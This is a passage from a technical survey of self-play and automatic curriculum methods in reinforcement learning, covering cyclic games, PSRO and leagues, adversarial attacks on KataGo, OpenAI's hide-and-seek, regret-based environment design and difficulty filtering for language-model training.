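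*DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained as the only learner in its traffic with policies that also drove up to ten of the surrounding vehicles during training. Average performance was about the same, even though the self-play policies received twice as many updates. The result comes from only one simulator and one set of tests, but it is a reason not to assume that filling the road with copies of the learner will make training more effective.

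Skild AI's company report *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned football in simulation by playing against recent versions of itself, with scoring as the only objective. After 140 simulated years of play, the company moved the policy to a physical robot. It says that dribbling, shielding the ball and tackling emerged without separate rewards. Skild AI published videos but no match scores and no comparison with a robot trained against a fixed opponent, so readers can't tell how much the improving opponent contributed.

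## Where competition stops adding difficulty

An evenly matched opponent keeps an agent's success rate near one half, but the agent can still stop improving. The players may have solved the game, or they may be cycling through the same strategies. They may share a weakness that neither exploits, or the environment may have no new strategies left to learn.

### Solved games

A vast number of possible strategies doesn't by itself keep a game difficult. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of distinct strategies for tic-tac-toe, each a complete plan for every position, above 10⁵⁶⁷. But two perfect players always draw, so once an agent plays perfectly, every game against its copy returns 0 and no attempt scores better than another.

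Tic-tac-toe players who have reached this point are in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each gesture at random with equal probability. Against an opponent who does this, every gesture earns an average reward of 0. Rewards still vary from game to game, but only by luck. If the players replay their draws, each wins half the time, so the learnability score is at its maximum even though neither has anything left to learn.

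Go on a small 9 × 9 board may be approaching this state. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program trained by self-play, has generated large books of opening moves for it. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most lines rated as draws have stayed stable, while the ratings of inferior moves have gradually moved towards 0% or 100%. Some other ratings still changed considerably, so this is not a proof. On the full 19 × 19 board, perfect play is far out of reach, and self-play is more likely to stall for some other reason.

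### Going round in circles

Suppose an agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. A successor trained against it learns to play paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock again. Each generation always beats its predecessor, but the fourth is identical to the first. A rating that only compared each generation with the previous one would keep rising as the cycle repeated.

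In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) distinguish this kind of false progress from real progress. They describe a game by a function φ(v, w), which is positive when agent v tends to beat agent w and negative when it tends to lose. For example, φ(v, w) can be v's probability of winning minus one half. Swapping the players flips the sign, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

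A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f and the result of a match is the difference between the two agents' ratings, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). It is cyclic if every agent's average score over all opponents is zero, so an advantage over one opponent comes with a disadvantage against another. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of this type is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game.

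Suppose, for example, that A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A and C are evenly matched. The scores for these pairings are 0.3, 0.3 and 0. An agent's rating is its average score against all three agents, counting 0 against itself. The ratings are therefore 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. Subtracting the differences in rating from the scores leaves the cyclic part.

| Pairing | Score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
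|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B against C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C against A | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

A is the best of the three overall, but after accounting for the differences in rating, the results form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins.

Self-play keeps the learning signal from fading as the agent improves. But beating the latest opponent implies beating all earlier ones only if the game is transitive or nearly so.

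Whether cycles hold an agent back depends on the game. *GARIP* (2026) compared plain self-play with a version that pulls the agent towards a running average of its past policies, and measured robustness by training a fresh opponent against each finished agent. The averaging made agents harder to exploit in the Coin Game (a simple two-player test), Connect Four and Othello. It weakened the agent in a piece-dropping game on a 3 × 4 board, where plain self-play didn't cycle.

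### Training against more than the latest opponent

The simplest remedy is to keep old versions of the agent as opponents. In fictitious self-play, each new policy trains to do as well as possible against an even mixture of all previous ones. If the first two policies play rock and paper, the third should play paper again, because paper beats rock and draws with itself, whereas scissors would beat paper but lose to rock. As the pool grows, its shares of rock, paper and scissors approach a third each. In two-player zero-sum games the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, though any single policy in the pool may still play only one gesture and be easy to beat.

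An even mixture wastes games on old opponents that the agent already beats easily. AlphaStar therefore played past opponents more often the more they beat it, and also played some games against current agents. Vinyals and colleagues compared the options in a simplified set-up. Plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, but its win rate against its hardest past version averaged only 46%. When half of the games were against hard past opponents, the rating was almost the same, at 1,540, but the win rate against the hardest past version rose to 71%. The agent trained by plain self-play had learned quickly but forgotten much of what it learned.

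The full AlphaStar league trained twelve agents at once, in three roles. Three main agents, one for each StarCraft II race, tried to beat everyone. Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The trainers periodically reset the exploiters, which encouraged them to find new strategies. The league accumulated almost 900 distinct players. DeepMind (2019) compared the exploiters to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing flaws, without trying to beat everybody else.

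In the simplified set-up, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also computed the Nash equilibrium over all the players the league had produced so far. It put little weight on old players, which suggests that the league was not cycling. But AlphaStar played people anonymously, so opponents couldn't study it, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the results don't measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

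Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, choose the mixture of opponents by calculation. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced the method, which repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy in the current set against every other and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and solve it, for instance for its Nash equilibrium, to get a mixture of policies.
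3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy that does as well as possible against this mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the set.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the set contains only rock, the next policy trained is paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next policy is scissors. With all three in the set, the equilibrium is an even mixture that no new policy can beat, so the method stops after two rounds of training. Self-play is the special case in which the mixture puts all its weight on the newest policy, so it would train rock again after scissors.

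In a larger game, the table grows with the square of the number of policies, and each entry requires playing many games. The equilibrium is also not always the best target. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey, cites evidence that policies trained against it can overfit to the few strategies it contains. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, treats finding a small set of strategies that still represents the whole game as the main research problem.

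Balduzzi and colleagues object that a set of policies can contain the equilibrium and still cover little of the game, since equilibrium play only guarantees breaking even. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses at random can't exploit an opponent who always plays rock. In their variant of PSRO, each policy in the equilibrium trains only against those it already beats or ties with, which encourages specialists. They tested it on Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. Their variant did best and self-play did worst, but they had judged self-play only by its final agent. When they kept every agent it had produced, self-play slightly outperformed two of the three PSRO variants, so some of PSRO's advantage may come from keeping old agents.

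These methods reduce exploitability but don't eliminate it. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes a two-player fighting game in which agents trained with leagues or PSRO were mostly harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. A new opponent trained against each of them still learned to win more than half of its games, and people could beat them fairly consistently by playing defensively and timing low kicks well. Trainers still use the older remedies. For example, the poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained against a league, saved past versions of itself and a set of deliberately weak hand-written players.

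### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that cycles matter most at intermediate skill. They picture a game as a spinning top whose height represents strength and whose width represents the amount of cycling. At the bottom are the few strategies that lose to everything. The middle is wide because players of similar ability can play many styles that counter one another. Near the top, style matters less and the stronger player usually wins.

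There is a proof that the middle is wide, meaning that it contains long cycles of strategies in which each beats the next. Two Go players can spend their opening moves placing stones on their own halves of the board, in an order that encodes an identification number of about 1,000 bits. Each then looks up the other's number in a prearranged table and plays to win or lose based on the entry. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Tic-tac-toe leaves room for only 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47. The proof shows how much cycling the rules allow, but no one would play this way in earnest, so it doesn't establish how much a learning agent will meet.

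The evidence for the narrowing at the top is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by running tree search at different depths, and found the expected shape in games that people play for fun. They then simulated learning with a population in which each new strategy had to beat the existing ones on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, nearly all runs reached the strongest strategies. In a purely cyclic artificial game, no population was large enough to stop the cycling.

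This would explain why AlphaZero did not need a league. Its search makes even early versions fairly strong, so it may have started above the widest part of the spinning top. AlphaStar started from imitation of human play, in a game with more cycles, and needed a more elaborate scheme. The explanation is plausible, but Czarnecki and colleagues fitted it to past successes, and their Go experiments used a 3 × 3 board. On the full board, other researchers soon found a short cycle involving a superhuman player.

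### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It used a tree search like AlphaZero's, but predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's own network. It could query that network but not see its weights.

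An untrained adversary would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn little, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. The adversary first played early versions of KataGo without search, then faced later versions and more search as its win rate rose.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computation. Wang and colleagues blocked this exploit with a hand-written rule and repeated the attack. The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

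Training this cyclic attack, named after the shape of the ring, took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

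KataGo beats the best humans and the adversary beats KataGo, but the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that play among very strong Go programs is mostly transitive. The result may still fit the spinning top picture, since the adversary is not a strong player. But if so, players near the top are less protected from weaker ones than the picture suggests.

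One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned the attack from game records and used it to win more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous head start. By contrast, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two free stones when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, with KataGo limited to 20 seconds a move. The deciding game was a quiet contest for territory.

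KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The existing adversary then won almost no games. After further training against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations, using a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, which by then included many more hand-made positions. The second was a nine-round arms race in which the victim learned to beat the latest adversary, and then a new adversary learned to beat the victim. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

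| Defence | New attack's win rate | KataGo-style victim's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The 91% came from a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating positions. This attack needed 6% of the victim's training computation but worked less well against deep search. All the other attacks in the table were variations on the ring. Humans find these variations similar and about equally easy to stop, but a victim that had learned to beat one often had no defense against the next.

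The defences did help. Each victim in the arms race soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and attacking the final victim took more computation at high levels of search. The separate adversary won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Finding new attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

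Since the transformer had the same weakness, they suspect self-play is the cause. In self-play, the opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way, so it makes the same error and doesn't build rings to exploit it. They don't rule out a more general limitation of deep learning, and no one in either study trained a Go program of this strength without self-play for comparison. They suggest PSRO or the method behind DeepNash, the Stratego program, as possible remedies, but tested neither.

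The attacks matter for the question of planning because KataGo does plan, by searching through thousands of continuations, but it relies on a network to judge the positions it reaches. KataGo's developer suspected that the network uses a local rule to decide whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. Such a rule would be a heuristic that self-play was unlikely to correct. More search helped, but even ten million simulations often failed to make up for the network's bad judgement.

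Recent work has found weaknesses in other self-play agents. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained an adversary to remove selected actions from agents playing poker and several other games. Within one family of poker games, the adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in the smallest version and 4.8 times as much in the largest, and the agents did not recover with further training. This test is harsher than Wang's because a real poker opponent can't remove a player's actions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes a way to look for such failures that needs less computation because it doesn't train an adversary. It searches directly for game situations that a trained agent handles badly.

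### Hide-and-seek

Even if both sides keep finding each other's weaknesses, they may run out of things to do in the environment. The best-known example is an OpenAI experiment described in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated space with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

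Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody received a reward during that period. After that, the hiders received 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, there was no other reward, including for using the boxes or ramps.

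| Stage | New strategy | Approximate games played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
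| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | After stage 5 |

Baker and colleagues expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth, which they call box surfing, depends on a quirk of the simulation. Agents can move themselves even when they are not touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it can move the box with it. Without this quirk, the arms race would probably have ended at the fourth stage.

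The later stages also needed a great deal of computation. In a test of scale, agents trained with the standard batch size of 64,000, where each item was ten consecutive time steps, took 132 million games and 34 hours to reach the fourth stage. Larger batches shortened the training time. A batch of 32,000 needed only slightly more games, but runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. During training, the network that estimated future rewards received information about the whole environment, including what was hidden from the agents. When Baker and colleagues limited its input to what the agents could see, training never got past the third stage on the same budget.

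Variety in the environment also mattered. All six stages appeared even with one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shapes, as long as the walls and starting positions were random. Without walls, varied teams reached four stages, while single agents reached only two. With everything fixed, the agents again reached two. The rules and the reward were the same in every case, so competition alone didn't determine how far the agents got. Much of the difficulty came from the random layouts the researchers supplied, and such layouts would also help in a fixed task suite.

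Baker and colleagues call the space of strategies "inherently bounded" and think the agents are unlikely to get beyond the six stages in this environment. Changing the rules produced other behaviour. In one variant, where hiders had to protect food, the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. The hiders instead pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation time and boxed them in. New environments can restart the process, but then people are again doing the task design that autocurricula were supposed to spare them.

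### What the hide-and-seek agents could reuse

To test whether the agents had learned anything general, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. They compared these agents with some that started from scratch and others that had first trained on a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
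| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Find the right order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the agents trained to explore |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower learning |

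The last result is surprising because building shelters is what the hiders had practised most. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with the original game for further training to separate them. They think that the gains on three tasks probably came from reusing the network's representation of objects and space, and that improvement on the other two would have required reusing whole skills.

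Agents saved at each of the six stages also took the tests. On the task of locking a box and returning, scores rose with every stage, and agents from the sixth did 20% better than those from the first. Agents from the first stage did extremely well at counting boxes, but later ones lost the ability. On the two building tasks, agents from all stages did about equally well, including those from before any tool use. The arms race seems to have improved the agents' memory for places, but hundreds of millions of games of moving and locking boxes gave them little they could use in another building task. With only three runs per stage, the tests could have missed a small benefit.

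## Generating tasks at the edge of the agent's ability

The hide-and-seek agents made problems for one another, but used walls, boxes and random layouts that researchers had supplied. Another family of methods drops the opponent and adapts the layouts instead. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, argues that varying the layouts at random is not enough, because a random layout from a large space of possibilities is unlikely to be useful. For example, blocks scattered at random on a grid almost never form a maze.

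### A game between a generator and an agent

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In unsupervised environment design, a developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls and the goal in a grid. Each complete choice of settings is called a level. A generator chooses levels, the agent trains on them, and the generator's next choice depends on how the agent did.

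The generator needs an objective of its own. If every level is worth the same to it, it picks at random, which is called domain randomisation. If it earns more when the agent scores less, it soon walls off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from a level that no one could solve. Dennis and colleagues proposed rewarding the generator for the agent's regret instead:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ).

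Here θ is the level, π is the agent's policy, U is the expected return, and π* is the best possible policy for that level. Regret is zero on a level the agent has mastered, and also on an impossible level, because the best policy fails there too.

Regret is high on any solvable level that the agent always fails, but such a level gives no learning signal. Discounting reduces this problem by lowering the regret on longer levels. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99 per step, the best return is about 0.90 on a level that takes 10 steps and 0.61 on one that takes 50, so an agent that fails both has more regret on the shorter one. A generator that maximises regret should therefore produce the easiest level that the agent can't yet solve, and move on when the agent learns it. Even that level may be too hard to learn from.

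### What the minimax-regret result guarantees

The generator gains exactly what the agent loses, so they are playing a zero-sum game. At a Nash equilibrium, the agent has a minimax-regret policy, meaning no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret over all levels.

Dennis and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, a policy that minimizes its worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible. Suppose every success returns between 0.8 and 1, every failure returns 0, and some single policy can solve all the solvable levels. That policy's regret is never more than 0.2. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 0.8 there, so it can't have the smallest worst-case regret. In general, the gap between the worst success and the best failure has to be wider than the spread of returns within either group.

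The result depends on several other assumptions. Training has to reach an equilibrium, and networks that learn against one another often don't. The generator has to use the true regret, and calculating it requires the best policy for every level. A single policy also has to be able to solve every level, which is impossible if two levels look identical but need different actions. Finally, the guarantee covers only the levels that the generator can produce. If it holds, the agent has solved all of them, so it is in much the same position as an agent that has mastered a fixed task suite.

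### A second agent as the yardstick

PAIRED, a method from Dennis and colleagues, estimates regret with a second agent because the best policy is unknown. In its maze experiments, the generator places the learner, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time. The learner and the second agent each attempt the finished maze several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the learner's average return. The generator and the second agent train to increase this estimate, and the learner trains to reduce it.

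If the second agent's best attempt scores 0.9 and the learner averages 0.3, the generator's reward is the difference, 0.6. The generator gets 0 if the goal is unreachable, because both agents score 0, but it also gets 0 for a solvable maze that neither agent can solve yet. The proof that PAIRED leads to a minimax-regret policy therefore assumes that the generator and the second agent have together found the best possible response to the learner.

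Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on unseen mazes designed by a person. PAIRED agents solved 40% of trials in one hard maze and 18% in another. Agents trained against a generator that minimised their score solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels solved neither maze. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, but the differences are large.

The generator is the weak part because it has to learn a difficult task from sparse rewards. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis et al., 2021) applied PAIRED to a car-racing game and found that the generator often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent. The estimated regret was high on these tracks, although there was little to learn from them.

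### Keeping and editing good levels

A simpler approach is to sample levels at random and keep the useful ones. In *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), each training episode either tries a new level or replays an old one. After each episode, the algorithm scores the level by the average size of the error in the agent's predictions of its own return.

The reasoning is that an agent accurately predicts failure on hopeless levels and success on mastered ones, but predicts worst on levels it sometimes solves. The algorithm ranks the levels by score and replays the high-ranking ones most often. It reserves a share of replays for levels it hasn't visited for a long time, because their scores are based on an older version of the agent.

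This improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games in Procgen, a standard set of games with computer-generated levels. The agents trained on the same 200 levels of each game, so the adaptive curriculum helped by changing which levels they practised and when, without adding new or harder ones.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues later extended the minimax-regret guarantee to replay. They replaced the prediction error with estimates of regret and stopped training the agent on new random levels, because such training pulls it towards policies that do well on typical levels at the expense of the worst case. The agent still plays new levels so that the algorithm can score them, but it learns only from replayed ones. The revised method did better than the original on unseen mazes and racetracks, despite learning from less data.

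Random search becomes less effective as the agent improves, because fewer and fewer random levels are hard enough. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore edited the levels that already scored well. Their method, ACCEL, repeats four steps:

1. Replay a level with high estimated regret and train the agent on it.
2. Make a few small random edits, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal.
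3. Have the agent play the edited level without training on it, and estimate its regret.
4. Keep the edited level if the estimate is high enough.

This works if small edits usually change regret only a little, so that levels similar to a useful one tend to be useful too. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built mazes with more blocks and longer solutions than the other methods produced. Parker-Holder and colleagues then tested the agents on 51 × 51-tile mazes, far larger than any in training. ACCEL agents solved 53% of them and agents trained with replay alone solved 25%, while the other methods failed.

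The successful agents approximately followed the left-hand rule, keeping the wall on their left until the exit appeared. This heuristic solves any maze whose walls are all connected, without requiring the agent to compare routes or remember where it has been. An adaptive curriculum raised the difficulty for hundreds of millions of steps, and the agents seem to have learned a rule that made planning unnecessary. They could see only a small area around themselves, which limited what planning could have achieved, but the result is still a clear case of harder tasks selecting for a better heuristic.

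ACCEL borrows the idea of editing from POET, an evolutionary method. Wang, Lehman and colleagues tested POET on a simulated two-legged walker in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). POET keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with its own agent. It mutates courses whose agents do well, for example by widening a gap. It keeps a new course only if an existing agent scores between 50 and 300 on it (230 counts as a solution), and it gives priority to unusual courses. It also regularly tries each agent on the other courses, and replaces a course's agent if another does better.

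Without these transfers and intermediate courses, agents failed on three of the hardest courses. When Wang and colleagues trained new agents directly on them, the best scores were 18, 40 and 14. The agents had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. POET solved all three courses, but with a separate specialist agent for each. ACCEL trains a single agent for all levels, and it reached courses of comparable difficulty with less than 0.5% of POET's simulation steps. The follow-up paper *Enhanced POET (2020)* describes the aim as a process that invents and solves new challenges without bound, but courses in the original experiments could vary only in stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness, each with a maximum value.

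### Scoring tasks by success rate

Both replay and ACCEL depend on estimates of regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether these estimates pick out useful levels. They took an agent that had learned to steer a simulated robot around obstacles, collected 2,500 levels covering the full range of success rates, and computed two common regret estimates for each level. One averages the amounts by which the agent did better than it had predicted. The other subtracts the agent's predicted return from the highest return it has achieved on the level.

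Neither estimate reliably identified the levels that the agent solved only some of the time. The first was weakly correlated with the learnability score, p(1−p), but so noisy that it also gave high priority to levels the agent had already mastered. The second had no correlation with learnability and only a slight one with the success rate. Methods meant to target the agent's weaknesses therefore spent much of its training on levels it could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicts its returns badly because it can see so little of its surroundings.

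They proposed using the learnability score directly. One justification is that p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the agent something to reinforce, and 1−p is how much room the agent has to improve. The product p(1−p) is then a rough measure of expected improvement.

Suppose that a trainer has three tasks and samples them in proportion to their scores.

| Success rate p | Learnability score p(1−p) | Share of training |
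|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 84% |
| 0.97 | 0.029 | 10% |

If practice then raises the middle task's success rate to 0.97 as well, its score falls to 0.029 and its share drops to 37%. The hard task's share rises from 7% to 25%, although the agent hasn't improved at it.

By default, Rutherford and colleagues' slightly different method, Sampling For Learnability, tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest scores. It then draws half of the training levels from these and half at random, and builds a new collection after 50 updates. The extra trials take computation, so the researchers reduced the number of training updates in several experiments to compensate.

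They compared methods by generating 10,000 random solvable levels and measuring each agent's success on the levels where it did worst. Their method, which chooses training levels by learnability, did best on this measure in single-robot navigation and in two grid worlds. In the navigation task, though, the average success rate over all levels was similar for every method.

An idealised version that scored levels by 1−p did about as well when the researchers gave it only solvable levels, where 1−p is close to the true regret. Without that restriction it did badly, because it chose impossible levels, where 1−p is 1. So the problem seems to be the practical estimates of regret rather than regret itself, at least for tasks like these.

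### Tasks that defeat the scores

The learnability score also has a serious weakness, which is that it favours tasks decided by chance. Suppose a level asks the agent to guess a coin toss, and the simulator tosses the coin after the guess. Every strategy succeeds half of the time, so the score stays at its maximum of 0.25 forever. In the three-task example above, the coin would take up 84% of training without teaching anything. The learning signal would still look healthy, because 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. The trainer would therefore keep making large updates towards whichever guess happened to be lucky.

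The true regret of this level is zero, because the best policy also wins only half of the time. But practical estimates of regret can be above zero. If PAIRED's second agent makes four guesses, at least one is right with probability 0.94. Subtracting the learner's average of 0.5 gives an estimated regret of 0.44. The estimate based on the highest past return is also too high, because it compares a past win, worth 1, with a predicted return of 0.5.

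The answer changes if the level itself determines how the coin lands but the agent can't see this. A policy made for that particular level would always guess correctly, so the regret is 0.5. This is called irreducible regret, because the agent can't reduce it without being able to tell a heads level from a tails level.

| Task (success pays 1, failure 0) | Success rate | Learnability score | True regret | Can the agent improve? |
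|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Solvable, but the agent always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes, but it has no signal yet |
| Learnable, solved half of the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Coin tossed after the guess | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | No |
| Coin fixed by the level but hidden | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | No |

Both scores are the same for the learnable task and the hidden coin, so neither can separate them.

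Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that irreducible regret can stop learning. In one experiment, the generator could choose ordinary mazes or T-shaped ones. In a T-maze, the goal was at the end of one arm, with nothing to show which, and the agent got a reward of 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. The agent could only guess, so its average reward was 0 and its regret was 1. Ordinary mazes gave a reward of at most 0.9, so their regret could not exceed 0.9. Replay with exact regret scores therefore trained the agent almost entirely on T-mazes, and it performed poorly on ordinary mazes that it could have learned.

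Another experiment offered 64 levers, only one of which was correct. The agent could see the correct lever on some levels but not on others, where the stakes were ten times higher. The replay method trained almost only on the levels where the answer was hidden. The resulting agent did as well as possible on those, succeeding about once in 64 tries, but it also failed when the answer was visible. Its policy was still minimax-regret, because that guarantee limits only the worst-case regret, which was so large on the hidden levels that the agent could fail the visible ones without exceeding it.

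The learnability score would probably have done better in the lever game, since guessing among 64 levers scores only 0.015. It would have failed in the T-maze too, because a guessing agent succeeds half the time.

Beukman and colleagues proposed a remedy that trains first on the levels with the highest regret, then on the levels that the agent can distinguish from those. The later training must not change what the agent does in situations it could have met on the earlier levels. This solved both the mazes and the visible levers, but it requires knowing which observations each level can produce, which is often impractical. The researchers designed these experiments to contain irreducible regret, and they say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate for the generator to keep choosing levels with irreducible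 regret, so better estimates could make the problem worse.

Another possible remedy is to score tasks by learning progress, or how much the agent's performance has changed recently. In *TEACH*, Chaudhary and Behera (2026) choose goals for which the agent's estimate of its own return has varied most over a recent window. On the coin task this estimate should settle at one half, so the score should fall to almost zero. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods on 11 robot-manipulation and maze tasks. This kind of score also has a weakness, because it cannot distinguish a task on which the agent has not yet made any progress from one on which it never will.

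### Filtering problems for language models

Trainers of language models use a cruder form of the same idea when they filter out problems whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. *DAPO (2025)*, which introduced this filter, reports that the number of problems with perfect scores kept rising during training, and that training reached the same performance sooner with the filter than without it.

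The filter acts much like a learnability score. With eight attempts per task, the three tasks in the earlier example would pass the filter with probabilities of 0.15, 0.99 and 0.22. If the trainer sampled them equally often before filtering, the middle task would make up about 73% of the batch, compared with 84% if sampling were weighted by p(1−p).

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning (2025)* goes further and keeps only problems of intermediate difficulty. For a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping problems with success rates between 0.3 and 0.7 worked best, raising scores by 3% on the AIME mathematics competition and 5% on another, the AMC. These gains are small, and AIME has only 30 problems a year. On a smaller model, selecting or ordering problems by difficulty ratings fixed before training improved on ordinary GRPO by at most 2.1%. Filtering by the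 model's current success rate did consistently better, which suggests that difficulty measured earlier, even on the same model, is a poor guide to what the model can learn from a problem now.

Filtering has drawbacks, mainly for hard problems. *Reinforce-Ada (2025)* argues that DAPO discards most hard problems before the model has had a fair chance to solve them, because it gives every problem the same number of attempts. It proposes giving hard problems more attempts. *Learning from Hard Prompts (2026)* argues that even when a rare correct answer gets through the filter, DAPO gives it too little weight, and proposes giving such answers larger advantages.

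Filtering may also stop helping later in training. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO (2025)*, accuracy peaked at around step 75, and after that the filtered run did worse than the unfiltered one while using more computation. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove a problem's correct answers and leave only wrong ones to compare. But the published DAPO method keeps or discards all the answers to a problem together, so the result may be specific to the paper's implementation.

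A filter can only choose among existing problems. Avoiding reward saturation altogether requires a source of new problems, so some researchers have language models write them.

### Environments written as code

Most of the generators described so far adjust a few settings, such as where the blocks go. In recent work, language models write environments as computer programs, so they can change the rules as well. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) applies this to Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights through a series of underground floors. Agents in Craftax usually improve quickly at first and then stall, because the later stages require many earlier skills.

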